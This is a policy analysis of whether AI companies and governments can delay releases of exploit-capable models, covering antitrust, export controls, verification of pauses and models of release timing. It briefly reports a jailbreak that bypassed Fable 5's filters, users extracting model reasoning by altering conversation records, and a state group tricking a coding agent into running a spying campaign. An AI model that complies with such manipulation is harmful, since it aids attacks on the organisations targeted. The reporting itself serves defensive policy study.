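The oldest arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities, with advanced cyberattacks among their priorities. The agreement can help a company learn sooner that a model is dangerous or that someone has found a way round its filters, but it doesn't oblige any company to delay a release.

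On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. They asked for the means to slow development if that becomes necessary, but the letter does not commit anyone to slowing down or delaying a release.

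In a September statement, the state legislators who led the drafting of three AI safety laws went further and called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September and set out three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Elon Musk came closest to addressing release. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose to keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He didn't promise to do so himself.

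Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. An agreement on release dates may not require full access, because evaluators would mainly need to know how capable each finished model is and who can use it.

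On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page accord is not legally enforceable. The companies promise internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they named no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore keep their promises and still reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models.

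The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could use those meetings to discuss a common threshold, but the accord doesn't require any company to hold back a finished model. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Amodei did propose waiting periods in his second essay, on 30 November, but they concern a different danger. He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. A company could obey either rule and still sell the model to the public on the first day. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that his proposals would also let regulators block the release of a model that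 posed an unacceptable risk or lacked adequate safeguards.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Does it affect release timing? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Sharing information about threats and capabilities | No |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days | Yes, but companies take part voluntarily |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | A request for tools to slow AI development | No |
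| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges, September | Outside evaluators inside each company | No |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Using a new model to improve its successors | No |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Assessment, testing and training | Regulators could block a release |

Anthropic may also be holding back models on its own. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says the company has paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Freedom Bunker is a weak source for this, but if it is right, Anthropic was withholding models in November while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and the two companies had announced no agreement.

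### Why rivals may not agree to delay

American competition law treats an agreement between two companies to wait very differently from separate decisions to wait. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI as a plain restriction of output, in which case a good safety reason probably wouldn't make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

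In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint is based on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public support for the same idea is weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit shows how risky it would be for companies to announce a common release date.

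A common minimum delay before release would help defenders most, but it also carries the greatest antitrust risk. Sharing technical details of threats is fairly safe, because the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of this kind were unlikely to raise concerns. Common tests are probably defensible too, if members don't use them to keep out competitors. Telling rivals a release date is riskier, because the date is commercially sensitive. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate release timing. Holland & Knight suggests that companies invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. That would be safer legally, but it wouldn't commit any company to wait.

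AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an April analysis which argued that even Project Glasswing might break the Sherman Act by giving its members exclusive use of Mythos Preview. The antitrust case against Glasswing looks weaker than the case against a joint delay, because Anthropic decided on its own to withhold its model.

Amodei wants the government to mediate or to grant a narrow antitrust waiver. Many officials and critics object. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would use both to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company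 could work with Anthropic and Google on safety without a waiver. The three were reportedly planning an industry standards body.

Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe. This is largely true of a company's own filters, which it can improve whatever its rivals do, but not of the head start defenders get, because no company can stop a rival from releasing a comparable model. Lehane and Kanter may both be right about safety standards, but that wouldn't settle whether companies can agree to delay releases.

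Several smaller remedies are available. Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. A favourable answer wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing. New guidelines would also help, because the government withdrew its guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced it by July 2026. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, but the bipartisan bill described in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) would cover only the sharing of threat information.

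The cleanest solution is a law that imposes the same waiting period on every developer. Companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with each other, and none could opt out. Congress had not passed such a law by December. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, covers risk management, company governance and outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

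### Meltdown and Spectre

Rival technology companies have kept serious security flaws secret together before, for seven months. On 1 June 2017, a researcher at Google told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in how modern processors run some instructions before knowing whether they are needed. The flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, could let one program read another program's passwords or other data. They affected most computers and phones, and on shared cloud servers one customer might have been able to read another's data.

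Google normally published flaws after 90 days, but this time the companies agreed to wait until 9 January 2018. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some Linux developers learned of the problem so that they could prepare fixes. Other researchers discovered the flaws independently during those months and agreed to keep quiet too, though any of them could have ended the secrecy by publishing.

Work on the repairs revealed the secret. Linux developers work in public, and in late 2017 people noticed them rushing through a large change that would slow many computers. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote to a public mailing list that AMD's chips didn't need the change, and his explanation hinted at where the flaw lay. The Register, a technology news site, published an outline of the flaw on 2 January. The next day an outside researcher showed signs of having reproduced the Intel flaw, and the companies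 published the details six days ahead of schedule.

By then the secrecy had lasted 216 of the planned 222 days, and some defenders had used the time well. Apple had sent out protections against Meltdown in December. Amazon said that all but a small percentage of its main cloud servers were protected, and Microsoft released a Windows update the same day. But several smaller cloud companies, the developers of OpenBSD and the US government's computer emergency team found out from the news. Some fixes also weren't ready. On 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing one of its Spectre updates because it was making computers restart unexpectedly.

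There is no well-documented case of criminals using either flaw on a large scale. The secrecy may have helped prevent this, but the flaws were also awkward to exploit, and criminals still had easier ways into most computers.

Direct competitors kept the secret for months, although any one of them could have revealed it. That is encouraging for AI companies, but these competitors had little to gain by talking and kept selling their chips throughout. An AI company that joins a delay, by contrast, gives up sales every month and can win customers by leaving early. The way the secret leaked is also a warning for programmes like Glasswing, because an attacker with a capable model can now use a public fix to develop an exploit within hours.

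### Does an agreement need the least cautious developer?

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Still, an agreement without the least cautious developer is worthless only if that developer would release before the members would have released without the agreement.

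Suppose company A would release a comparable model three months into the defenders' head start, and company B after four months. Company C is the least cautious and won't sign any agreement, but it can't release one until 9.5 months in. If A waits alone, B's release ends the head start at four months. If A and B agree to wait a year, the head start lasts 9.5 months, more than three times as long as it would if neither waited, though C still decides when it ends.

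The gain in 2026 would have been smaller. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed in April to limit models that build browser exploits to vetted users, OpenAI would not have released GPT-5.6 generally in July. Z.ai would still have offered GLM-5.3 through its own servers on 14 August, unless having fewer American models to copy had slowed it down. Defenders would have gained about six weeks at most against attackers who could get past OpenAI's filters, and no time against those the filters stopped. Maintainers were fixing roughly 3.4 open-source flaws a day, or about 140 in six weeks.

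Future agreements might give defenders more time. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. If he is right, an agreement among American laboratories could extend a head start from two or three months to six or more. The measured lags of four to seven months for open-weight models suggest a smaller gain.

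The agreement's members would have to change as the leading companies change. In September, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. An agreement between those two might have been enough then. Google has since released four Gemini 4 models and says the latest leads an index of coding ability, so leaving Google out would now be a serious gap. All three companies have signed the White House accord, along with Meta and xAI, so its regular meetings would be a natural place to discuss release timing if the law allows it.

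When companies are evenly matched, a partial agreement achieves much less. Suppose six rivals would each take 12 months on average to release a comparable model, independently and with the same chance every month. The first release then comes after two months on average. If three agree to hold back for as long as necessary, the average rises only to four months, because any of the other three can still end the head start. If five agree, it rises to 12. The first three companies to agree add two months and the next two add eight, so those that sign early gain little from holding back unless others follow.

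This is one reason voluntary agreements are hard to start. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement even though both would be better off cooperating. But developers release new models every few months, so a company that breaks one agreement has to expect its rivals to refuse the next. That threat matters more to a company that expects to lead again than to one with a single chance to overtake the others. Embedded evaluators could also help by assuring each member that its rivals aren't secretly preparing an early release.

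## Can foreign and open-weight developers be brought in?

An agreement among American companies would not cover Chinese developers, including Z.ai, whose open weights ended defenders' head start on exploit-building in August. A government cannot simply order a foreign company to hold a model back, but it can try to slow the model's development or persuade the company's own government to delay the release. By the start of December 2026, the US had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, China had proposed export licences for the weights of its largest models, and the two governments had agreed to notify each other of serious AI incidents. None of these measures clearly required a Chinese developer to delay a model because it was good at building exploits.

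### What one government can do alone

Most measures available to a single government either slow a foreign developer's progress or bind only companies at home.

| Measure | Delays a foreign model's arrival? | Delays its release once it is ready? | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | Probably, but slowly | No | Companies that sell chips |
| Action against distillation | Only if the developer relies on copying | Only if it fears sanctions | Companies that copy, if anyone can prove it |
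| Testing before release | No | No | Domestic developers, so far voluntarily |
| Ban on publishing weights | No | No | Domestic developers |
| Limits on using foreign weights | No | Perhaps, if lost customers matter enough | Domestic users |

Chip limits have probably slowed Chinese developers. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* credits the limits with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. By 20 October no Chinese developer had released a model trained with as many as 10²⁶ calculations, and the largest training run behind a released model had used about a fifth of that, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). But Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at building exploits without training a new base model, so a shortage of chips for very large training runs may do little to delay this skill. Chip limits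 could even encourage open release, because a company without enough chips to serve many foreign customers can let them run the model on their own machines.

American officials have threatened to act against distillation. In April Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused China of stealing from American laboratories on an "industrial scale", and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Companies have done more. In October Anthropic stopped users from altering the record of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning, and separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). These steps delay a rival only to the extent that it learns from American models.

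Testing can warn defenders about a foreign model but can't stop its release. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American government institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot didn't need either government's permission to publish the weights.

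A ban on publishing weights would bind American developers, but Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Cloud computing might be one. If American cloud companies had to check who was running a model like GLM-5.3, attackers without their own hardware would have more trouble using it, at least until they found a less careful host abroad.

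### Eighteen days in June

The US government's most forceful intervention in 2026 was against Anthropic. On 12 June, three days after the company put Fable 5 on sale, a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required it to get a licence before providing its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because it applied export controls both to AI models and to access to them.

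The US government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. The government had not published the order when lawyers examined it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic understood the trigger to be the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found, which bypassed Fable 5's filters. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

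Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach people who were not supposed to have them. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice quoted by Willison (2026).

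Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the suspension. A foreign company that had just lost Fable 5 could freely download GLM-5.2 instead, and the directive did not bind Z.ai. But Z.ai can't have trained the model in response to the suspension in only four days. For attackers, GLM-5.2 was also a poor substitute, because its ExploitBench score was less than half of Mythos Preview's.

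The episode shows that the US government can make an American company withdraw a model within hours. It is much weaker evidence that export controls can lengthen defenders' head start. The directive applied to a company that already had strong filters, and it took Mythos 5 away from defenders too, although the Commerce Department authorised its release to some trusted partners. At worst, defenders lost the newest model for 18 of the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A licence requirement would have mattered more if an American company had been about to publish the weights of a comparable model, because it might have prevented an irreversible release.

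### Where US policy stands on open weights

At the end of November the US government was considering making US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that it uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. The aim was to discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing, and it was unclear whether the idea had much support. It was much milder than banning Chinese open weights or punishing the companies that publish them, neither of which the government had done.

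A ban on use would be expensive for American companies. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes that figure from a November report by two congressional committees, which also found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The committees want the US to build up its own open-weight models.

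That would make American companies less dependent on China, but it wouldn't give defenders more time, since an American open-weight model could end their head start just as GLM-5.3 did. Forcing Airbnb to disclose its chatbot's origin would not affect attackers.

### China's draft rules

China's government may do more to delay the release of Chinese model weights than the US government can. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk, developers would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model passed any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes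 the size threshold more narrowly, as applying only to models also trained on "important data", which could endanger national security if it leaked.

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how dangerous it is in attackers' hands. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the two-trillion threshold, but completed no browser exploits in government tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, though no Z.ai model reaches the threshold. GLM-5.3 might still need a licence as a top-ten model, but the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

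China's draft would also ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. If officials apply the ban to general models that can build exploits, it would block the kind of release that ended the head start in August. If they apply it only to purpose-built hacking tools, developers could keep publishing models like GLM-5.3.

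The draft would also exempt technology that is already public, and it offers automatic licences for exports involving open-source AI. ChinaTalk points out that developers therefore have a reason to release large models before the rules become final. Foreign customers could still use restricted models online, so a Chinese company could keep its weights in China and sell access worldwide. Attackers would then have to get past the company's filters, and those on GLM-5.3 were weak.

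Public comments closed on 15 November, and Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a proposal that month. Beijing has long tried to have both openness and control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for "security and controllability". In August, Webster (2026) warned in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* against reading his call for openness as a decision to keep publishing models regardless of the risks.

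### What Chinese developers stand to lose

Chinese companies have used open weights as a business strategy. ChinaTalk says they gave up revenue and gained trust, brand recognition and users around the world. Airbnb told the congressional committees that open models gave it "full flexibility", compared with "limited flexibility" from proprietary ones. A developer that stopped publishing weights would lose much of this advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

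It could give up exploit-building and lose much less, because a customer-service department doesn't need it. Several companies have begun to do this. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. These companies had reasons of their own to act, since the government had announced its draft ban and CrowdStrike, a security company, had reported that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

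Removing material about cyberattacks from a model's training data is a more durable safeguard than teaching the model to refuse, because restoring a missing skill takes more work than undoing refusals. A well-funded group might restore the skill by letting the model practise, as Z.ai did, but an opportunist probably couldn't.

Defenders lose their head start if DeepSeek or Z.ai publishes first, even if Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba hold back. Z.ai did withhold GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks. But it presents its models' ability to find flaws as a service to defenders, so it has more to lose than Tencent does from weakening that ability. A rule that covered every Chinese developer would remove the temptation for any one of them to be less cautious than the others.

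### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September the two governments set up a consultation framework and a crisis line for advanced AI. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo* describes a mechanism for the governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Axios reported at the time that the next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

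There is no good evidence that the release of cyber-capable weights is on the agenda. An incident line is useful after a model has caused trouble. For example, American officials could use it to ask whether an attack on a power company came from the Chinese government or from criminals using a Chinese model. It doesn't give defenders more time to prepare before such a model is released.

Neither the US nor China wants criminals to have a strong exploit-building model, though each may want one for itself. China's commerce ministry justified its draft partly by the risk that non-state attackers would misuse AI against infrastructure, and the US acted in June because it feared misuse of Fable 5. The two governments could start with advance notice of open-weight releases above an agreed score on a public test. A minimum delay would help defenders more but be harder to negotiate, because Chinese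 companies rely on open weights more than American ones do.

### How could one side believe the other?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the US could convince rivals that it would not use a huge AI lead to threaten their survival, a harder promise than one to delay publishing weights. They describe four kinds of costly signal and a fifth approach, the foreclosure guarantee, which makes the feared act difficult or impossible.

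| Mechanism | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: breaking the promise carries a later cost | A public pledge that would damage the country's reputation if broken | A dominant country may not care |
| Sunk costs: the country pays now, whatever it does later | Spending on safeguards today | An aggressive country would also pay, to hide its plans |
| Instalment costs: it keeps paying, whatever it does | Continued spending on safeguards | The same |
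| Reducible costs: it pays now and recovers the money by keeping the promise | Placing AI chips in another country, which could seize them | The amount may be too small to matter |
| Foreclosure guarantee | Building AI that lacks a dangerous ability or refuses to use it | Hard to build and very hard to verify |

Patell and Guest doubt that any one of their near-term measures would be enough, but think several together might be. The measures include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over a first strike. But a promise made today may not hold once a country is much more powerful, or if its leaders or their aims change.

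The first problem is much smaller for an agreement on open weights. A country that publishes a model doesn't gain enough power to ignore the consequences, and the other side can still restrict chips, sales or future cooperation. Tying hands should therefore work better here than in the case Patell and Guest studied.

Verification is their other main difficulty. A rival would have to believe that the known AI systems lack the dangerous ability, or would refuse to use it, and also that no secret system exists. Checking for secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

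### A pause that gets harder to police

An agreement to stop training needs that kind of inspection, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long it could last. In the model a follower advances through its own research, at speed $a$, and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share $\delta$ of the gap between them. If the leader stops, there is less and less to learn from it, so progress slows. In the simplest version, where $a$ is constant and the starting gap is $G_0$, the follower catches up after

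$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

In Gan's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops training. But a company that withholds a model usually keeps training better ones, so its rivals still have plenty to learn from it. If the follower keeps pace, it reaches the withheld model's level after about six months instead of 12.

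Gan's model also allows a rough comparison between chip limits and action against copying. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a stand-in for chip limits, extends the 12 months to 13.3, while halving diffusion extends them to 14.9. This favours action against copying only if diffusion supplies most of a follower's progress, which nobody has measured. Diffusion also covers more than distillation.

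Now suppose both countries pause. Their installed computing power keeps growing, so a follower that secretly resumes training catches up faster the later it starts: in 12 months at the beginning, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. The other side has less time to discover the cheating and respond. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. If inspectors uncover cheating at an average rate of $m$ per month and have $w$ months to do so, the follower will comply only if

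$$m \geq \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{3.2-1}{2.5-1} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}$$

Neither country will spend more on inspection than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At the inspection cost Gan assumes, that allows an inspection rate of about 0.056 a month, which can sustain cooperation only while the follower's window is at least 6.9 months. The paper's main result is that voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile 18.9 months into the pause, when the window shrinks to that length. The agreement could last at least 31.8 months if inspection cost half as much, but could never start if it cost twice as much.

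The payoffs and the price are illustrative, so 18.9 months isn't a forecast for the US and China. The direction of the result is more reliable. An agreement to stop training can become harder to police even while both sides comply, because unused computing power makes cheating quicker. Rivals with similar computing power also have less time to respond. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement at the same price.

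### Checking a release instead of a training run

A limit on publishing weights would avoid most of this inspection, because nobody would need to count chips or search for hidden data centres. As with an agreement among companies, a breach would be obvious, and either government could download the model and measure how well it builds exploits. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out before the planned release of the model's weights, which suggests that outsiders can sometimes test a foreign model in time.

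A breach would be harder to remedy, though. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival training secretly can resume its own training and recover much of its position. Published weights cannot be recalled, so an agreement would have to deter publication by threatening penalties. A government might also claim that the weights had leaked, which would be plausible because Stable Diffusion's weights leaked before their planned release. The agreement would therefore need to penalise poor security as well as deliberate publication.

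A release limit would also leave each government free to use its own country's unreleased models. Chinese and American intelligence services could use them while criminals and opportunists had to wait. Preventing this would require the intrusive inspections that a release limit was meant to avoid.

### What smaller countries would lose

Limits on open weights would make most of the world even more dependent on companies in the US and China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that these two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind leading AI models. Few other states can afford to train such models. The June directive cut off businesses and governments in allied countries without warning and left them no remedy under their contracts. That is a strong argument for keeping a model that no foreign government can switch off.

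Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as one form of insurance, alongside guaranteed access to closed models, shared regional computing and ordinary security work. This last measure may matter most for now, because the AI-assisted attacks they review relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They also warn that politics could undermine the insurance. China's draft rules, published in October, support this warning because a country relying on Chinese open models could lose access to future versions.

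Attackers can misuse closed models too. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. But Anthropic found the campaign, which it could not have done if the group had been running an open-weight model itself.

The objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay of a few months. A hospital in Kenya that waits six months for a model's weights loses little if the makers of its software use the model to fix flaws in the meantime. It loses more if nobody is fixing its custom-built systems, or if the delay keeps getting longer. Models that are weaker at attack and better at defense, such as those Tencent and Moonshot now publish, could meet part of the need without any delay.

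Vetted access for foreign defenders would meet more of it, provided they could count on keeping that access. After June, a promise from the US government may not be enough. One of Patell and Guest's ideas is for the US to place some of the computers that run a withheld model in an allied country, under that country's control. This could help by making it harder for the US to cut off access, but each additional site would give thieves another chance to steal the weights.

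## When should a cautious developer stop withholding?

A developer that expects a rival to release a comparable model soon should usually give many more defenders access before that happens. It should offer its model to the public once its filters work, and stop blocking a task once the attackers it worries about can do that task with someone else's model. Withholding for longer can delay defenders more than attackers, because attackers often have ways to get such a model that defenders don't.

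### Who waits longer?

Commey compares sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, with ordinary defenders. While a developer withholds its model, attackers find a good enough substitute after a random time $T_S$ and defenders after a random time $T_D$. Each group's chance of finding one is constant over time, with yearly rates $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_D$, so the average waits are $1/\lambda_S$ and $1/\lambda_D$ years. Commey's main example uses illustrative rates of 0.95 and 0.70, which were not estimated from data and give average waits of about 13 months for attackers and 17 for defenders.

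Commey then adds up the time each group has the capability, counting later years for less at a discount rate $\rho$:

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\rho(\lambda_i + \rho)}$$

The total is larger for whichever group finds substitutes faster, so restriction gives attackers an advantage in access exactly when $\lambda_S > \lambda_D$. If the developer had published the model at once, both groups would have had it from the start. With $\rho = 0.35$, the attackers' advantage in the example is worth about two months.

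A rival's open release raises both rates equally if attackers and defenders can use it straight away. The difference between the rates then comes from routes that only attackers have, such as theft, distillation and stolen accounts.

This result does not show that the developer should release the model, because release also gives it to people who had no other way to get the capability. The chances below of having the capability after one year are based on Commey's rates and the assumption that everyone can use a published model immediately.

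| Group | If the developer withholds | If it publishes the weights | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 100% | 39 points |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Opportunists with no other route | Near 0% | 100% | Nearly 100 points |

Defenders gain more than sophisticated attackers, but opportunists gain the most. The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers take six months on average to find a substitute and defenders take two years, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. After a year, release still adds slightly more to attackers' expected capability than to defenders'.

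### How fast must attackers be before release is better?

Commey ranks four policies by their benefits minus their harms:

- controlled access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers or behind a vetting process;
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release at a set time $\tau$;
- immediate open weights with safeguards built in;
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions.

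The faster attackers find substitutes, the less harm control prevents, so there may be a speed above which open release is better. Let $M$ be the total harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the start. Let $D$ be how much worse open release would be than control if those attackers could never find a substitute. In the simplest version of Commey's model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, open release becomes better once $\lambda_S$ exceeds

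$$\lambda_S^* = \rho\,\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}, \qquad \theta = \frac{D}{M}$$

If $D$ is half of $M$ and $\rho$ is again 0.35, release is better when attackers need less than 34 months on average to get a substitute. If $D$ is 90% of $M$, the threshold falls to four months. If $D$ is at least as large as $M$, release is not better even if every sophisticated attacker already has a substitute, because the harm from opportunists or from irreversibility would be too great. The argument that attackers will get the model anyway is therefore sufficient only for someone who has already weighed those other harms.

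Commey also ran a fuller version with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3% of cases, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was lowest and in 38.2% when it was highest.

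For a company in Anthropic's position, the main gap in Commey's model is that it counts both an AI model limited to 50 chosen organisations and a filtered one on sale to everyone as controlled access, and treats public release only as the release of open weights. It therefore can't show whether Anthropic should have moved from Project Glasswing to Fable 5, and its results in favour of open weights don't support removing the filters from a hosted model.

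### Will the repairs be ready in time?

Early access gives a defender an exclusive benefit only if its repairs are in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer's own public release at time $\tau$. Suppose a defender finishes at a constant rate $\mu$ per year, and write $\lambda$ for the attackers' rate. The chance that it finishes in a short interval $dt$ around time $t$ is $\mu e^{-\mu t}\,dt$, and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

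$$P = \int_0^{\tau} \mu e^{-\mu t} e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

This is the formula Commey proves. If repairs take four months on average ($\mu = 3$) and the window lasts six months ($\tau = 0.5$), the chance of success is about 65% at Commey's attacker rate of 0.95 per year. If attackers need only five months on average ($\lambda = 2.4$), close to the 4.7 months that GLM-5.3 took, the chance falls to 52%.

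| Average time to finish repairs | Attackers need about 13 months | Attackers need 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 93% | 83% |
| 2 months | 84% | 70% |
| 4 months | 65% | 52% |
| 12 months | 32% | 24% |

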